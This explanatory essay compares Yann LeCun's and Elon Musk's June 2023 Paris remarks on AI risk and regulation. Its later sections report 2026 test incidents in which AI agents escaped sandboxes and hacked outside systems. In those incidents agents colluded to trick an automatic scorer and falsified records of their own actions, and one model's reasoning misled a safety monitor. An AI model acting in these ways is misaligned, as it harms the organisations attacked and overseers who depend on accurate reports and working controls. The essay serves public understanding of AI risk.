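# Yann LeCun and Elon Musk on AI risk in Paris, June 2023

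## What was said in Paris, and where

In mid-June 2023, Yann LeCun and Elon Musk both spoke in Paris about where artificial intelligence might lead, and they disagreed. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the fear of AI escaping human control preposterous. Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and owned Twitter, said that advanced AI could end in catastrophe and needed regulation. Both men were on the programme of Viva Technology (VivaTech), a yearly fair for technology companies and startups. LeCun made his remark at a Meta event the day before the fair opened, though some later accounts leave the impression that he made it on the fair's stage.

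### The fair, the speakers and their terms

VivaTech's seventh edition ran from 14 to 17 June 2023 at the Porte de Versailles exhibition centre. *AI is dominating VivaTech 2023* (Walsh, 2023) reported 2,400 startups, twice as many as in the first year, and more than 2,000 investors. Attendance passed 150,000, according to The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From Viva Technology 2023* (2023).

Maurice Lévy, who led the advertising group Publicis for thirty years, started the fair in 2016. As he told Ahmed (2026) in *I had to turn down President Obama*, Publicis wanted to mark its 90th anniversary, somebody suggested finding 90 startups, and 6,500 applied. Lévy invited them all and took the idea to the financial newspaper Les Echos and to Bernard Arnault, whose luxury group LVMH owns the paper. The first fair had no plan or budget, and about 45,000 people came. In 2023 Lévy, by then chairman of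 Publicis, interviewed Musk himself.

LeCun was also a professor at New York University. He had won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, the method behind nearly all current AI. Journalists call the three the "godfathers of AI". LeCun has since left Meta, and *Learning Abstractions*, by LeCun and Manyika, lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

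Some terms recur in what both men said. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained mainly to predict text, and ChatGPT is the famous example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the most capable humans. Musk calls it "digital superintelligence", though on stage he switched quickly between that and AGI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This could happen through an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and gain lasting power over people. It could also happen through people using AI to do terrible things to each other, and the two are easy to confuse in the reporting of that spring.

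### The quarrel in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months millions of people were using chatbots. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. At the start of May, news came that Hinton had left Google. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hinton had quit to speak more freely about AI's potential harms.

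The first reports of Hinton's departure from Google mostly emphasised the misuse of AI. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) linked his regret about his life's work to the difficulty of stopping "bad actors". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) highlighted his warning about convincing hoaxes, but also his advice that scientists make sure they can control AI before expanding it further, so worries about both misuse and control were there from the beginning.

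On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement of 22 words. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short because a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The brevity also let people who agreed on little else sign, because it didn't commit them to a view of how extinction might come about, how likely it was or what governments should do.

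Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list. LeCun was not on it when Roose wrote that day, and IT Brew (2023) noted on 5 June that he was still absent. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but adds that "leaders from Meta", LeCun's employer, "have not signed". A missing signature is weak evidence of a person's opinion, but LeCun stated his clearly two weeks later.

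The three prizewinners disagreed less than a headline setting "godfathers" against each other suggests. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though he put that many years off. He differed from Hinton and Bengio on whether people could be trusted to keep such machines safe. Bengio, by Taylor's account, had said that watching AI turn into a possible threat left him feeling "lost". He and LeCun were soon on opposite sides of a formal debate. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, on the proposition that AI research and development poses an existential threat.

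### Tuesday 13 June: Meta's press event

Meta invited reporters in Paris that Tuesday to see its latest AI research. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, attended and published his account, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, the next day. According to Kahn (2023), LeCun called one particular scenario "just preposterous", in which people accidentally build a superintelligent AI that escapes their control before they realise what has happened.

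Taylor, also writing for Fortune, reported the remark on Thursday 15 June. She too placed it at a press event in Paris on the Tuesday, but she quoted LeCun as saying "preposterously ridiculous" and applied the phrase to the whole idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity. LeCun may well have used both phrases at the event. The difference in what he was dismissing matters more than the wording, because someone can find a sudden, accidental takeover absurd and still think AI gravely dangerous in other ways. Kahn heard LeCun and reported the narrower claim, so his version is the safer one to rely on for what LeCun called preposterous.

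A third report confirms the date and the host. Agence France-Presse (AFP), in a dispatch The Star ran as *Meta guru says ChatGPT-style AI is out-of-date* (2023), wrote that LeCun spoke to reporters on 13 June at a Meta launch event in Paris. AFP did not use the "preposterous" line. Its story was that Meta's chief scientist thought the technology behind ChatGPT was at a dead end ("Today AI and machine learning really sucks"). It covered the fears about AI in one sentence, which said LeCun believed that both the fears and the excitement grossly inflated what the technology could do.

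Meta had gathered the press to announce I-JEPA, an image model that learns to predict the abstract content of hidden parts of a picture instead of filling in each missing pixel. LeCun presented it as a first step away from LLMs. Kahn also saw a business motive, since investors and journalists had been complaining that Meta lagged behind its rivals in generative AI. He placed LeCun's remarks within a broader pushback by AI optimists that week, which included a 7,000-word essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. LeCun used the famous phrase in passing at this product announcement, with no opponent present and no audience from the fair.

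### Wednesday 14 June: the panel and the vote

VivaTech opened the next morning, and LeCun spoke there on a panel with Jacques Attali, an economist and former adviser to President François Mitterrand. In that session, he talked about dogs and dishwashers to show how limited existing systems were. Walsh, who called his appearance a highlight of the first day, quoted him calling AI "an amplifier of human intelligence" and adding that better things happen when people are smarter.

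The mood is the same as on Tuesday, but the word "preposterous" does not appear in Walsh's report, and Kahn and Taylor both date it to the day before. LeCun may still have used the word on stage, since Walsh printed only one sentence from the entire panel. But the widely reported quotation comes from Meta's event.

The European Parliament voted the same Wednesday on the AI Act, the European Union's proposed law on artificial intelligence. Mondaq reported the result as 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The vote adopted Parliament's negotiating position, so Walsh overstated it when he wrote that the EU had "passed the world's first legislation" of its kind. Parliament still had to agree a text with the European Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. IAPP reported that the first round of those talks was due that evening. Parliament's draft sorted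 uses of AI by risk. It banned some outright, including social scoring and real-time biometric surveillance, and, in Kahn's summary, put heavy transparency duties on the companies behind generative models.

LeCun had criticised proposals to regulate AI on Tuesday, before the vote. An hour and a half after the result, two specialists in AI governance discussed ethics and liability on a VivaTech stage, and one of them, Sacha Alanoca, called the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. President Emmanuel Macron, who announced another €500 million for French AI during his visit to the fair, was among those worried that the EU's rules would hold innovation back.

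Extinction risk came up at VivaTech that week but was not the main subject, and people who came to hear about it had to wait until Friday. In a recording of one session, Dailymotion's *The New Human Age*, the moderator mentions "questions around extinction risk" in her opening remarks and moves straight on to which jobs are in danger. The Innovator's round-up of AI risks from the fair covers biased algorithms, copyright, models that make things up and harm to the workforce, but not superintelligence.

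### Friday 16 June: Musk and Lévy

The organisers announced Musk's appearance on 8 June, less than a week before the fair opened. Managers (2023), a Tunisian business site, reported that Lévy would lead a conversation with Musk, and named LeCun among the other speakers. Demand for seats was so high that the fair moved the conversation to the Dôme de Paris, a 4,000-seat hall that EM360Tech describes as usually reserved for musicals.

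Musk met the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in Rome on Thursday before coming to Paris. On Friday he had lunch with Arnault, whom he had recently overtaken again as the world's richest person, and met Macron, who wanted a Tesla factory for France. Malay Mail (2023) describes him taking the stage to shouts of "we love you Elon".

About 4,000 people were in the hall, according to both Berthelot (2023), in *Elon Musk says ‘corrosive’ Twitter is improving for most users*, and a dispatch from the Spanish agency EFE carried by Diario de Los Andes. The interview covered Tesla, rockets, Twitter, brain implants and AI. Musk said that superintelligence posed a great danger, that carelessness in creating AGI could bring "potentially a catastrophic outcome", and that AI should be regulated.

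### Two appearances, no exchange

LeCun and Musk never shared a stage in Paris. LeCun spoke to reporters on Tuesday and to the fair's audience on Wednesday, and Musk spoke on Friday in a different hall. None of the reports of Musk's interview has him mentioning or answering LeCun. Video Highlight's *Elon Musk delivers speech at VivaTech*, a machine-made summary of Sky News's video of the interview, doesn't mention LeCun either. The summary is only modestly reliable, since it attributes some of Musk's answers about Twitter to Jack Dorsey, a Twitter co-founder, but it follows the conversation from start to finish and so is some evidence that Musk didn't mention LeCun. The closest the two came may have been through Macron. LeCun told reporters on Tuesday that he had personally advised the president on AI policy in recent days, and on Friday Macron said he wanted to discuss AI with Musk.

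Photographs seem to have first led people to merge LeCun's two appearances. Kahn's text is clear that he heard the remark at Meta's event, but the picture above it shows LeCun on the VivaTech stage on 14 June, and the caption goes straight from that appearance to the word "preposterous". Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* (2023) put a screenshot of the Wednesday panel above remarks that the article itself dates to Tuesday. It never mentioned Meta's event, so a reader would naturally assume that LeCun made all the remarks on the panel.

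By July, ABC News, in a passage reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), had reported that LeCun said "preposterously ridiculous" to MIT Technology Review. He may have repeated the phrase to a second outlet, but the wording is identical to what Taylor had reported from Paris five weeks earlier, and a mistaken attribution is at least as likely.

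Taylor's article of 15 June, published the day before Lévy interviewed Musk, already contrasted LeCun's remarks with Musk's warnings that AI would hit people "like an asteroid" and might "go Terminator". Musk had made those statements earlier and elsewhere.

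## LeCun's case that takeover fears are preposterous

LeCun never set out his case in Paris as one argument. He joined up the parts in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from later that year. It comes to five claims:

1. Machines will overtake people in intelligence, but only after years or decades, and not by surprise.
2. Large language models are unsafe, but they are not the machines that will do the overtaking.
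3. The wish to dominate belongs to human nature, and people wrongly project it onto machines.
4. People keep control, because they test systems in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), can switch them off and can choose not to build them.
5. Engineers will make advanced AI safe in the course of inventing it, as they did with the turbojet.

Slow progress can only postpone a takeover. To rule one out, LeCun has to rely on his claims about what machines will want and whether people can stop them. Events in 2026 tested those claims the most.

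### Years away, and by another route

LeCun expects superhuman AI and looks forward to it. According to CNBC's *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* (2023), he told the VivaTech panel's audience that "we should not see this as a threat", because everyone would have the equivalent of a personal staff smarter than themselves.

LeCun has been vague about when such machines will arrive. In Paris he said they were many years off. Reviewing the Munk debate in *Munk AI debate*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) took him to be allowing for human-level AI in 5 to 20 years. LeCun has also said that the kind of system he favours may need about a decade to mature (Fortune, 2025). Five years would be very little time to prepare, so his reassurance has to rest mostly on his confidence that people will see such machines coming. He told Kahn and the other reporters that stumbling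 into superintelligence is "not the way anything works in the world".

LeCun admitted to TIME that researchers, "including me, have been surprised by how well LLMs have worked". This is a problem for his case, because if the people who build these systems can misjudge them that badly, they could also miss the approach of something more dangerous. He answered that the surprise concerned a technology that does not lead to truly intelligent machines, and called LLMs "an off-ramp" on the highway to them.

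An LLM writes one word at a time and feeds each word back in to help predict the next. LeCun told reporters that such systems make things up, can't be steered reliably and may never have guardrails that users can't get around. He said people who call them unsafe are right, "but it's also not the future". On this view, much of the fear of AI comes from picturing a superintelligence as a giant chatbot with a chatbot's faults.

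On the Wednesday panel, LeCun said chatbots are limited because they learn from text, and most human knowledge "has nothing to do with language". An AI could pass the American bar exam but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes. He said a nine-month-old is surprised to see an object float in mid-air, while a five-month-old isn't, and nobody knew how to give a machine that kind of understanding. Until somebody did, he argued, machines wouldn't reach even the level of a dog or a cat.

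These examples are good evidence that chatbots in 2023 were far from humanlike, but weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A system that is useless in a kitchen could still break into computer networks and do great damage through the internet.

LeCun also told Kahn and the others that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon LLMs for better algorithms. That has not happened. Fortune (2026) noted from Davos that LLMs still underpinned all the leading AI models in January 2026, and they still lead the field at the end of the year.

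He still holds the underlying view. Back at VivaTech in 2026, he called people who expect LLMs to lead to superintelligence "LLM pilled". He granted that the models are useful, even superhuman at translation and some coding, but said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) wrote up, he said of the hundreds of billions of dollars bet on the opposite view, "It's complete BS." On 12 October he told reporters in Seoul that today's AI replays knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

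LeCun may still be right that LLMs will hit a ceiling. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed. But a claim about an eventual ceiling is much harder to test than a forecast about what companies will be using in a few years. The exceptions LeCun made in Seoul are also big, because AI systems run on software and containing a dangerous one would depend on software too.

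### Whether a machine would want to take over

Taylor reported that LeCun dismissed the idea that AI will take over the world as "a projection of human nature on machines". On the panel, LeCun blamed science fiction for the idea that robots smarter than people would want to rule them, and said there was "no correlation between being smart and wanting to take over".

LeCun gave TIME two reasons. His first was that the people who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent. His second was that evolution produced the desire to dominate in social species that live in hierarchies. Orangutans, he said, are clever but not social, and have no urge to dominate anybody.

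This argument works against anyone who thinks intelligence by itself breeds ambition. The more serious worry is that some things are useful for almost any goal. Suppose a company tells a capable system to keep a factory's output as high as possible. More money, computing power and access would all help. Switching the system off might reduce output, so the system also has a reason to prevent that. Nobody told it to seek power or survival, but with enough foresight it would see that both serve its goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. LeCun's orangutan fits the pattern well enough, since an animal with no interest in ruling the forest still takes the fruit and runs from hunters.

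Fortune reported that Bengio has made a version of this warning, about companies building machines with their own "preservation goals". But the argument shows only that a system would have a reason to seek resources, and gives little indication of how strong that reason would be. A system with a small task, a short time horizon and firm limits on what it may do would gain little from extra resources.

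LeCun's reply is to "hard-wire" certain objectives into a system so that it could not produce any output that broke its guardrails while it worked on a task. He told TIME that choosing the guardrails would be a problem, but not as hard as people think, because it resembles writing laws for people. This is a better answer than his orangutan example, and a different one, because it treats obedience as something engineers must achieve. He had made the same point on the panel, saying that people need to make these systems "controllable and basically subservient to humans".

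Byrnes thinks this is where he and LeCun really disagree. He thinks LeCun's design would fail and would produce human-level AIs that pursue their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". Byrnes adds that if LeCun accepted this technical point, many of LeCun's other arguments would no longer hold. Nobody has built such a system near human level, so neither man can show that he is right. The comparison with laws is not very reassuring, though, because clever people put so much effort into finding loopholes.

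### Sandboxes, the off switch and the choice not to build

LeCun trusted people to catch any machine that turned out badly. He told reporters in Paris that humans collectively are "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power to systems" they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes. He said even a very smart AI would run in a data centre that people could switch off. Taylor also quoted him as saying, "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

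The "you" in that sentence covers many people. A company that stops because its tests look worrying falls behind competitors that carry on, and the competitors know it. According to Fortune (2025), Bengio argues that the race between AI companies could bring extinction closer, and has said that even a 1% chance of it would be unacceptable. LeCun has described the same pressure. At VivaTech in 2026, French Tech Journal reported, he complained that the labs chase the same benchmarks and poach each other's engineers, so none of them can risk deviating. He was explaining why they all build LLMs, but the same pressure would make it even harder for a lab to stop building altogether.

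By Byrnes's account, LeCun argued in the Munk debate that good people would use powerful, good AIs to stop bad people from making bad ones. This argument deals with malicious developers better than with hasty ones. It also works only if somebody already knows how to make a powerful AI that stays good.

### The turbojet

LeCun, the son of an aeronautical engineer, takes his favourite analogy from aircraft. Asking how to make human-level AI safe, he said, is like asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" Nobody could have answered, because nobody had invented one. Engineers later made jet engines so reliable that hundreds of people can cross an ocean together at close to the speed of sound without much worry.

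LeCun aimed his version for TIME at Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that the first superintelligence could escape human control as soon as it is turned on. LeCun compared this scenario to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, loading a thousand passengers and sending it over the ocean without a test flight. In fact, engineers spent decades refining airliners. He said it is easy to imagine hundreds of ways for an engine to explode and much harder to design one that doesn't.

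TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. This is the analogy's weak point. After a plane crash, investigators could study the wreckage and manufacturers could change the design. Nobody could apply the lessons of an AI failure that killed everyone or permanently ended human control.

LeCun's best answer is that the first failure won't be that large. According to 박, he said in Seoul that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. If he is right about the pace, early failures will be small enough to learn from. The jet analogy therefore depends on AI advancing without a sudden jump, so it can't be used as evidence that no jump will happen.

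LeCun's argument also justifies less certainty than he draws from it. He told TIME that engineers "haven't even begun to solve" the safety of superintelligent AI because they don't yet have a good design for one. That is a fair reason to discount detailed stories of doom, but it is equally a reason to discount confidence that all will be well. Byrnes compares LeCun's position to saying that fire is no threat to a city because the fire brigade always puts it out. The fire chief can't talk that way, even if an onlooker can. Jet engines became safe partly because engineers spent their careers worrying about how the engines might fail.

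### The test incidents of 2026

The first serious test of LeCun's claims about sandboxes and motives came in the summer of 2026. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from the environments where OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the agents' hacking skills, and broke into other organisations' computers.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents didn't worry him and were "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" and labs that didn't understand cybersecurity.

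*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account of the OpenAI case. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark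 to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, that LLMs "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan".

OpenAI could redact the report, and the investigators had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the enormous transcripts. Still, the report is hard to reconcile with LeCun's phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do". The agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They were pursuing a passing score, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for but not the same.

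The investigators' main findings did not suggest that the agents wanted to rule anybody, and LeCun can fairly claim that as support. But the resource-seeking argument doesn't require a desire to rule. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), a blogger who has long taken takeover fears seriously, saw instrumental convergence in the report and pointed to the agents' secondary motive of gaining general knowledge and capability. This is a modest example, a long way from seizing power, but it does show agents with an ordinary goal seeking access and information that nobody had offered them.

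Anthropic's incidents look better for LeCun at first. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported in July that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It later found a fourth case. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

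In July the company had called the cases closer to operational failures, but in September it called the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The researchers reran the worst case, involving Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly went ahead anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped once it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

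LeCun and Anthropic agree about the leak but disagree about whether it was the whole problem. A separate case counts against LeCun because a leaky sandbox can't explain it. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions online, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

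His diagnosis also weakens his own case more than his critics'. In 2023 he assumed that people would be sensible enough to test systems carefully in sandboxes. In 2026 he said that some of the world's leading labs had designed their sandboxes horribly. He could reply that these were tests, not the reckless release he had in mind, but the sandbox was supposed to let people find out whether a system is dangerous before it can hurt anyone.

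LeCun's condition, "if you realize it's not safe", looks weaker too, because people can't decline to build a dangerous system if they don't notice the danger. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that its models would behave this badly, and in a later trial the reasoning of Mythos 5 persuaded one of the company's automatic monitors that nothing real was at stake. Some of OpenAI's agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

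The summer's failures fit the turbojet analogy better. They were small compared with a catastrophe, and engineers studied them and made changes. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company is cautious about the improvement because the newer models did harm only after stating that the setting was simulated, as it was this time.

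### Keeping research open

LeCun concluded in 2023 that governments should leave research alone. Keeping it "under lock and key" would be a mistake, he said in Taylor's report. He particularly disliked a proposal, backed by OpenAI and Microsoft, for new agencies that would license the training of very large models. Kahn reported that LeCun thought the companies wanted to suppress competition from startups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

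LeCun's opinions clearly suited Meta, which had released many of its most advanced models and datasets freely, and Kahn thought the match was probably no coincidence. LeCun told TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent". Meta had meant to restrict its LLaMA language model to selected researchers, but the whole model leaked online, and in early June two US senators wrote to ask whether the company had been irresponsible. LeCun argued that open models had been around for several years without the wave of disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered germs that people had predicted.

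His later career is some evidence that he meant it. Inside Meta, he and the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for releasing Llama 2, the next version, until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. Meta has since become much less open and LeCun has left, but he was still making the argument at VivaTech in 2026, and more angrily. French Tech Journal reported that he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal" and compared opponents of open AI to people who resisted the printing press.

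LeCun now has a different stake, as his own company has raised more than $1 billion on the bet that LLMs are a dead end. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said in 2026, because they have an interest in talking up the power of their products, according to Capacity, which cited Axios. None of these interests settles whether a licence for the largest models would be a good idea, since a company can support a sound rule for selfish reasons. LeCun's own favourite example supports this point, because governments certify airliners before they carry passengers and don't leave the decision to the manufacturers.

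## Musk's case for regulating advanced AI

Musk's argument for regulation was short and spread across the interview. Early on, he told Lévy about the danger and asked for rules. According to Video Highlight, he didn't explain why he expected machines to become so powerful until later, when the conversation turned to AI and the making of advertisements.

### What he told Lévy

Musk's argument starts with the claim that people have had an advantage over other creatures because they are smarter, and that this advantage is about to end. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, quoted him as expecting "something that is smarter than the smartest human", even "way smarter". Musk gave Lévy no evidence for this, but LeCun also expects machines to overtake people, so on this point they disagree mostly about timing.

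Musk then said that the results could vary enormously. In the good case, AI and robots bring an "age of abundance" in which "any goods or services that you want, you can just have", as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says A.I. will bring ‘an age of abundance’*. Musk thought a good result was the most likely, "but that's not every possible outcome", as EM360Tech quoted him. He said people therefore had to minimize the chance of something going wrong.

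In the passages that reporters quoted, Musk never said whether the catastrophe he warned of would be an AI takeover or people misusing AI. A regulator would need to know which, because stopping misuse depends largely on who can use a model, while preventing a takeover depends on how companies train and test it.

Musk's argument ends with the general principle that whatever endangers the public needs "some kind of referee", by which he meant a regulator. Teslarati reports this part most fully. Musk had held this view for years. On a Tesla earnings call in 2017, he said that such a risk "deserves at least insight from the government" (Fortune, 2017). In February 2023, he told a summit in Dubai that AI was a bigger risk than cars, planes or medicine (Tesla North, 2023).

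That comparison is the best support for his principle. Governments regulate all three, so anyone who wants to exempt a more dangerous technology needs to explain why. But the comparison doesn't show how governments should regulate AI. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, while a drug company must get approval before it sells a new medicine. Under the first system, an AI company could release a model after certifying it itself, and under the second it would have to wait for government permission.

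### No referee for Twitter

Lévy then asked whether it would be a good idea to regulate Twitter too. Musk answered with a flat "no", according to the EFE dispatch in Diario de Los Andes.

Musk's argument that anything that endangers the public needs a referee would seem to apply to Twitter too, since he said he had bought it hoping to reverse its "corrosive effect" on civil society. He accepted that the law applied to Twitter but objected to more of it, because in his view each country's laws set the limits of free speech and going further leads to censorship. He told the broadcaster France 2 that Twitter would obey the EU's laws on disinformation and hate speech (Euronews, *Twitter will respect EU laws to combat disinformation, Elon Musk says*, 2023).

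Musk could defend the difference by saying that a society can recover from a bad social network but not from a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. That seems right, but his principle would then cover only risks of enormous and irreversible harm, rather than every public risk. That principle is easier to defend, and it would justify far fewer rules than the EU was writing that week.

### Why "probably good" is compatible with "regulate"

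Even if AI will probably turn out well, a small chance of a very large loss can justify the considerable expense of a regulator. Musk gave Lévy no figure for that chance, but a later estimate can illustrate his argument. By 2024 he was putting the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20%.

Suppose the chance is 20% and good rules would halve it. A good outcome was already likely at 80%, and the rules raise that to 90%. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points saves 800 million lives on average. (In any actual future, of course, either everybody survives or nobody does.)

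The rules would also delay medicines and keep some products from being built. If the benefits of AI in the good future count as 100 and extinction as 0, the expected value is 80 without rules and 90 with them, before subtracting any benefits lost because of the rules. The two options would be equal if the rules eliminated a ninth of AI's benefits. Counting extinction as 0 favors opponents of regulation, since it treats everybody's death as no worse than missing out on those benefits.

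| Risk without rules | Risk if rules halve it | Lives saved on average | Share of AI's benefits the rules could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 800 million | about 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 400 million | about 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 40 million | about 0.5% |

So Musk's argument can hold even if disaster is unlikely, but the risk must be more than tiny, because in the bottom row even mildly clumsy rules would do more harm than good. Anyone who puts the risk near zero, as LeCun does for a takeover, can accept this arithmetic and still oppose the rules.

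The weak point is the claim that regulation would halve the risk. Nobody has shown that any particular rule would do this, and the 10 to 20% estimate is itself a guess. Some developers will also be out of the regulator's reach. Suppose they account for 10 points of a 20% risk. Rules that halve the other 10 points would lower the total to 15%. But if the developers out of reach then took the lead and became more reckless, raising their share to 15 points, the total would return to 20%.

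Musk said that even if there were an AI apocalypse, he would want to be alive to see it, "and hopefully not cause it". Kahn took the last part as a joke. Musk's willingness to accept the risk for himself is separate from the case for regulation, which is that everyone else would have to take the risk too.

### The missing rule and the pause

Musk recommended "strong regulation for AI", though AFP's reporter noted that he did so "without specifying". He proposed no agency, no threshold for the size of a model and no penalty. He was most specific when an audience member asked about rules for LLMs. According to Video Highlight, he replied that regulators should have insight into LLMs and every other form of AI. He had also used the word "insight" in 2017. Insight is a sensible place to start, since officials can't write good rules for a technology they know nothing about, but regulators also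 need the power to enforce those rules.

The only specific measure Musk had signed his name to was the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023, which covered any AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In Paris he stood by the pause, according to a Reuters report published in The Star as *Elon Musk repeats call for artificial intelligence regulation* (2023). He admitted that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it, and said he had signed because he wanted his opinion on the record.

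The critics had said much the same about its chances. Mollman collected several of them:

- Hinton thought a pause made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here".
- Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called it "sort of a collective action problem" and supposed that the letter's organisers had meant to start a conversation.
- Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI startup Cohere, said it was "not plausibly implementable" and that debating extinction by a superintelligent AI was an absurd use of people's time.

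Only Gomez was dismissing the danger. Hinton had signed the extinction statement two weeks before, and his quarrel was with the remedy.

Pichai's objection is a better argument against a voluntary pause than against regulation. When companies can't slow down because each expects the others to carry on, the usual solution is a law that binds them all. Hinton's objection is harder to answer, because American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories.

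Three years later, the tools for slowing AI development were still missing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build them in case a slowdown became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They conceded that a pause would be hard to enforce, but regarded this as a problem to work on.

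### His own AI company

Musk had incorporated an AI company, xAI, in Nevada in March 2023, the same month as the letter. He announced it in July, less than four weeks after he spoke with Lévy. A halt to anything beyond GPT-4 would have kept the leading companies from advancing while a newcomer caught up, so it is reasonable to suspect that he wanted a pause for commercial reasons. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) describes him as someone who "long played it both ways".

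It is less convincing as an explanation of his whole position, because he had been asking for government oversight since at least 2017. His and xAI's responses to actual rules are better evidence.

In August 2024, shortly before California's legislature voted on SB 1047, Musk wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that it was "a tough call" but that the state should probably pass the bill. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it even though it could well have covered his own company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

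In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta did not sign any of the code. xAI's choice was convenient, but it fits the narrower principle that Musk's answer about Twitter depends on, which is that governments should regulate catastrophic risks and as little else as possible.

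### From the regulator to the rivals

For the rest of 2023, Musk repeated what he had told Lévy. In September, he told US senators that AI was a double-edged sword (Edgerton, 2023). In November, on stage with Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, he said that regulation "will be annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing" (Fortune, 2023).

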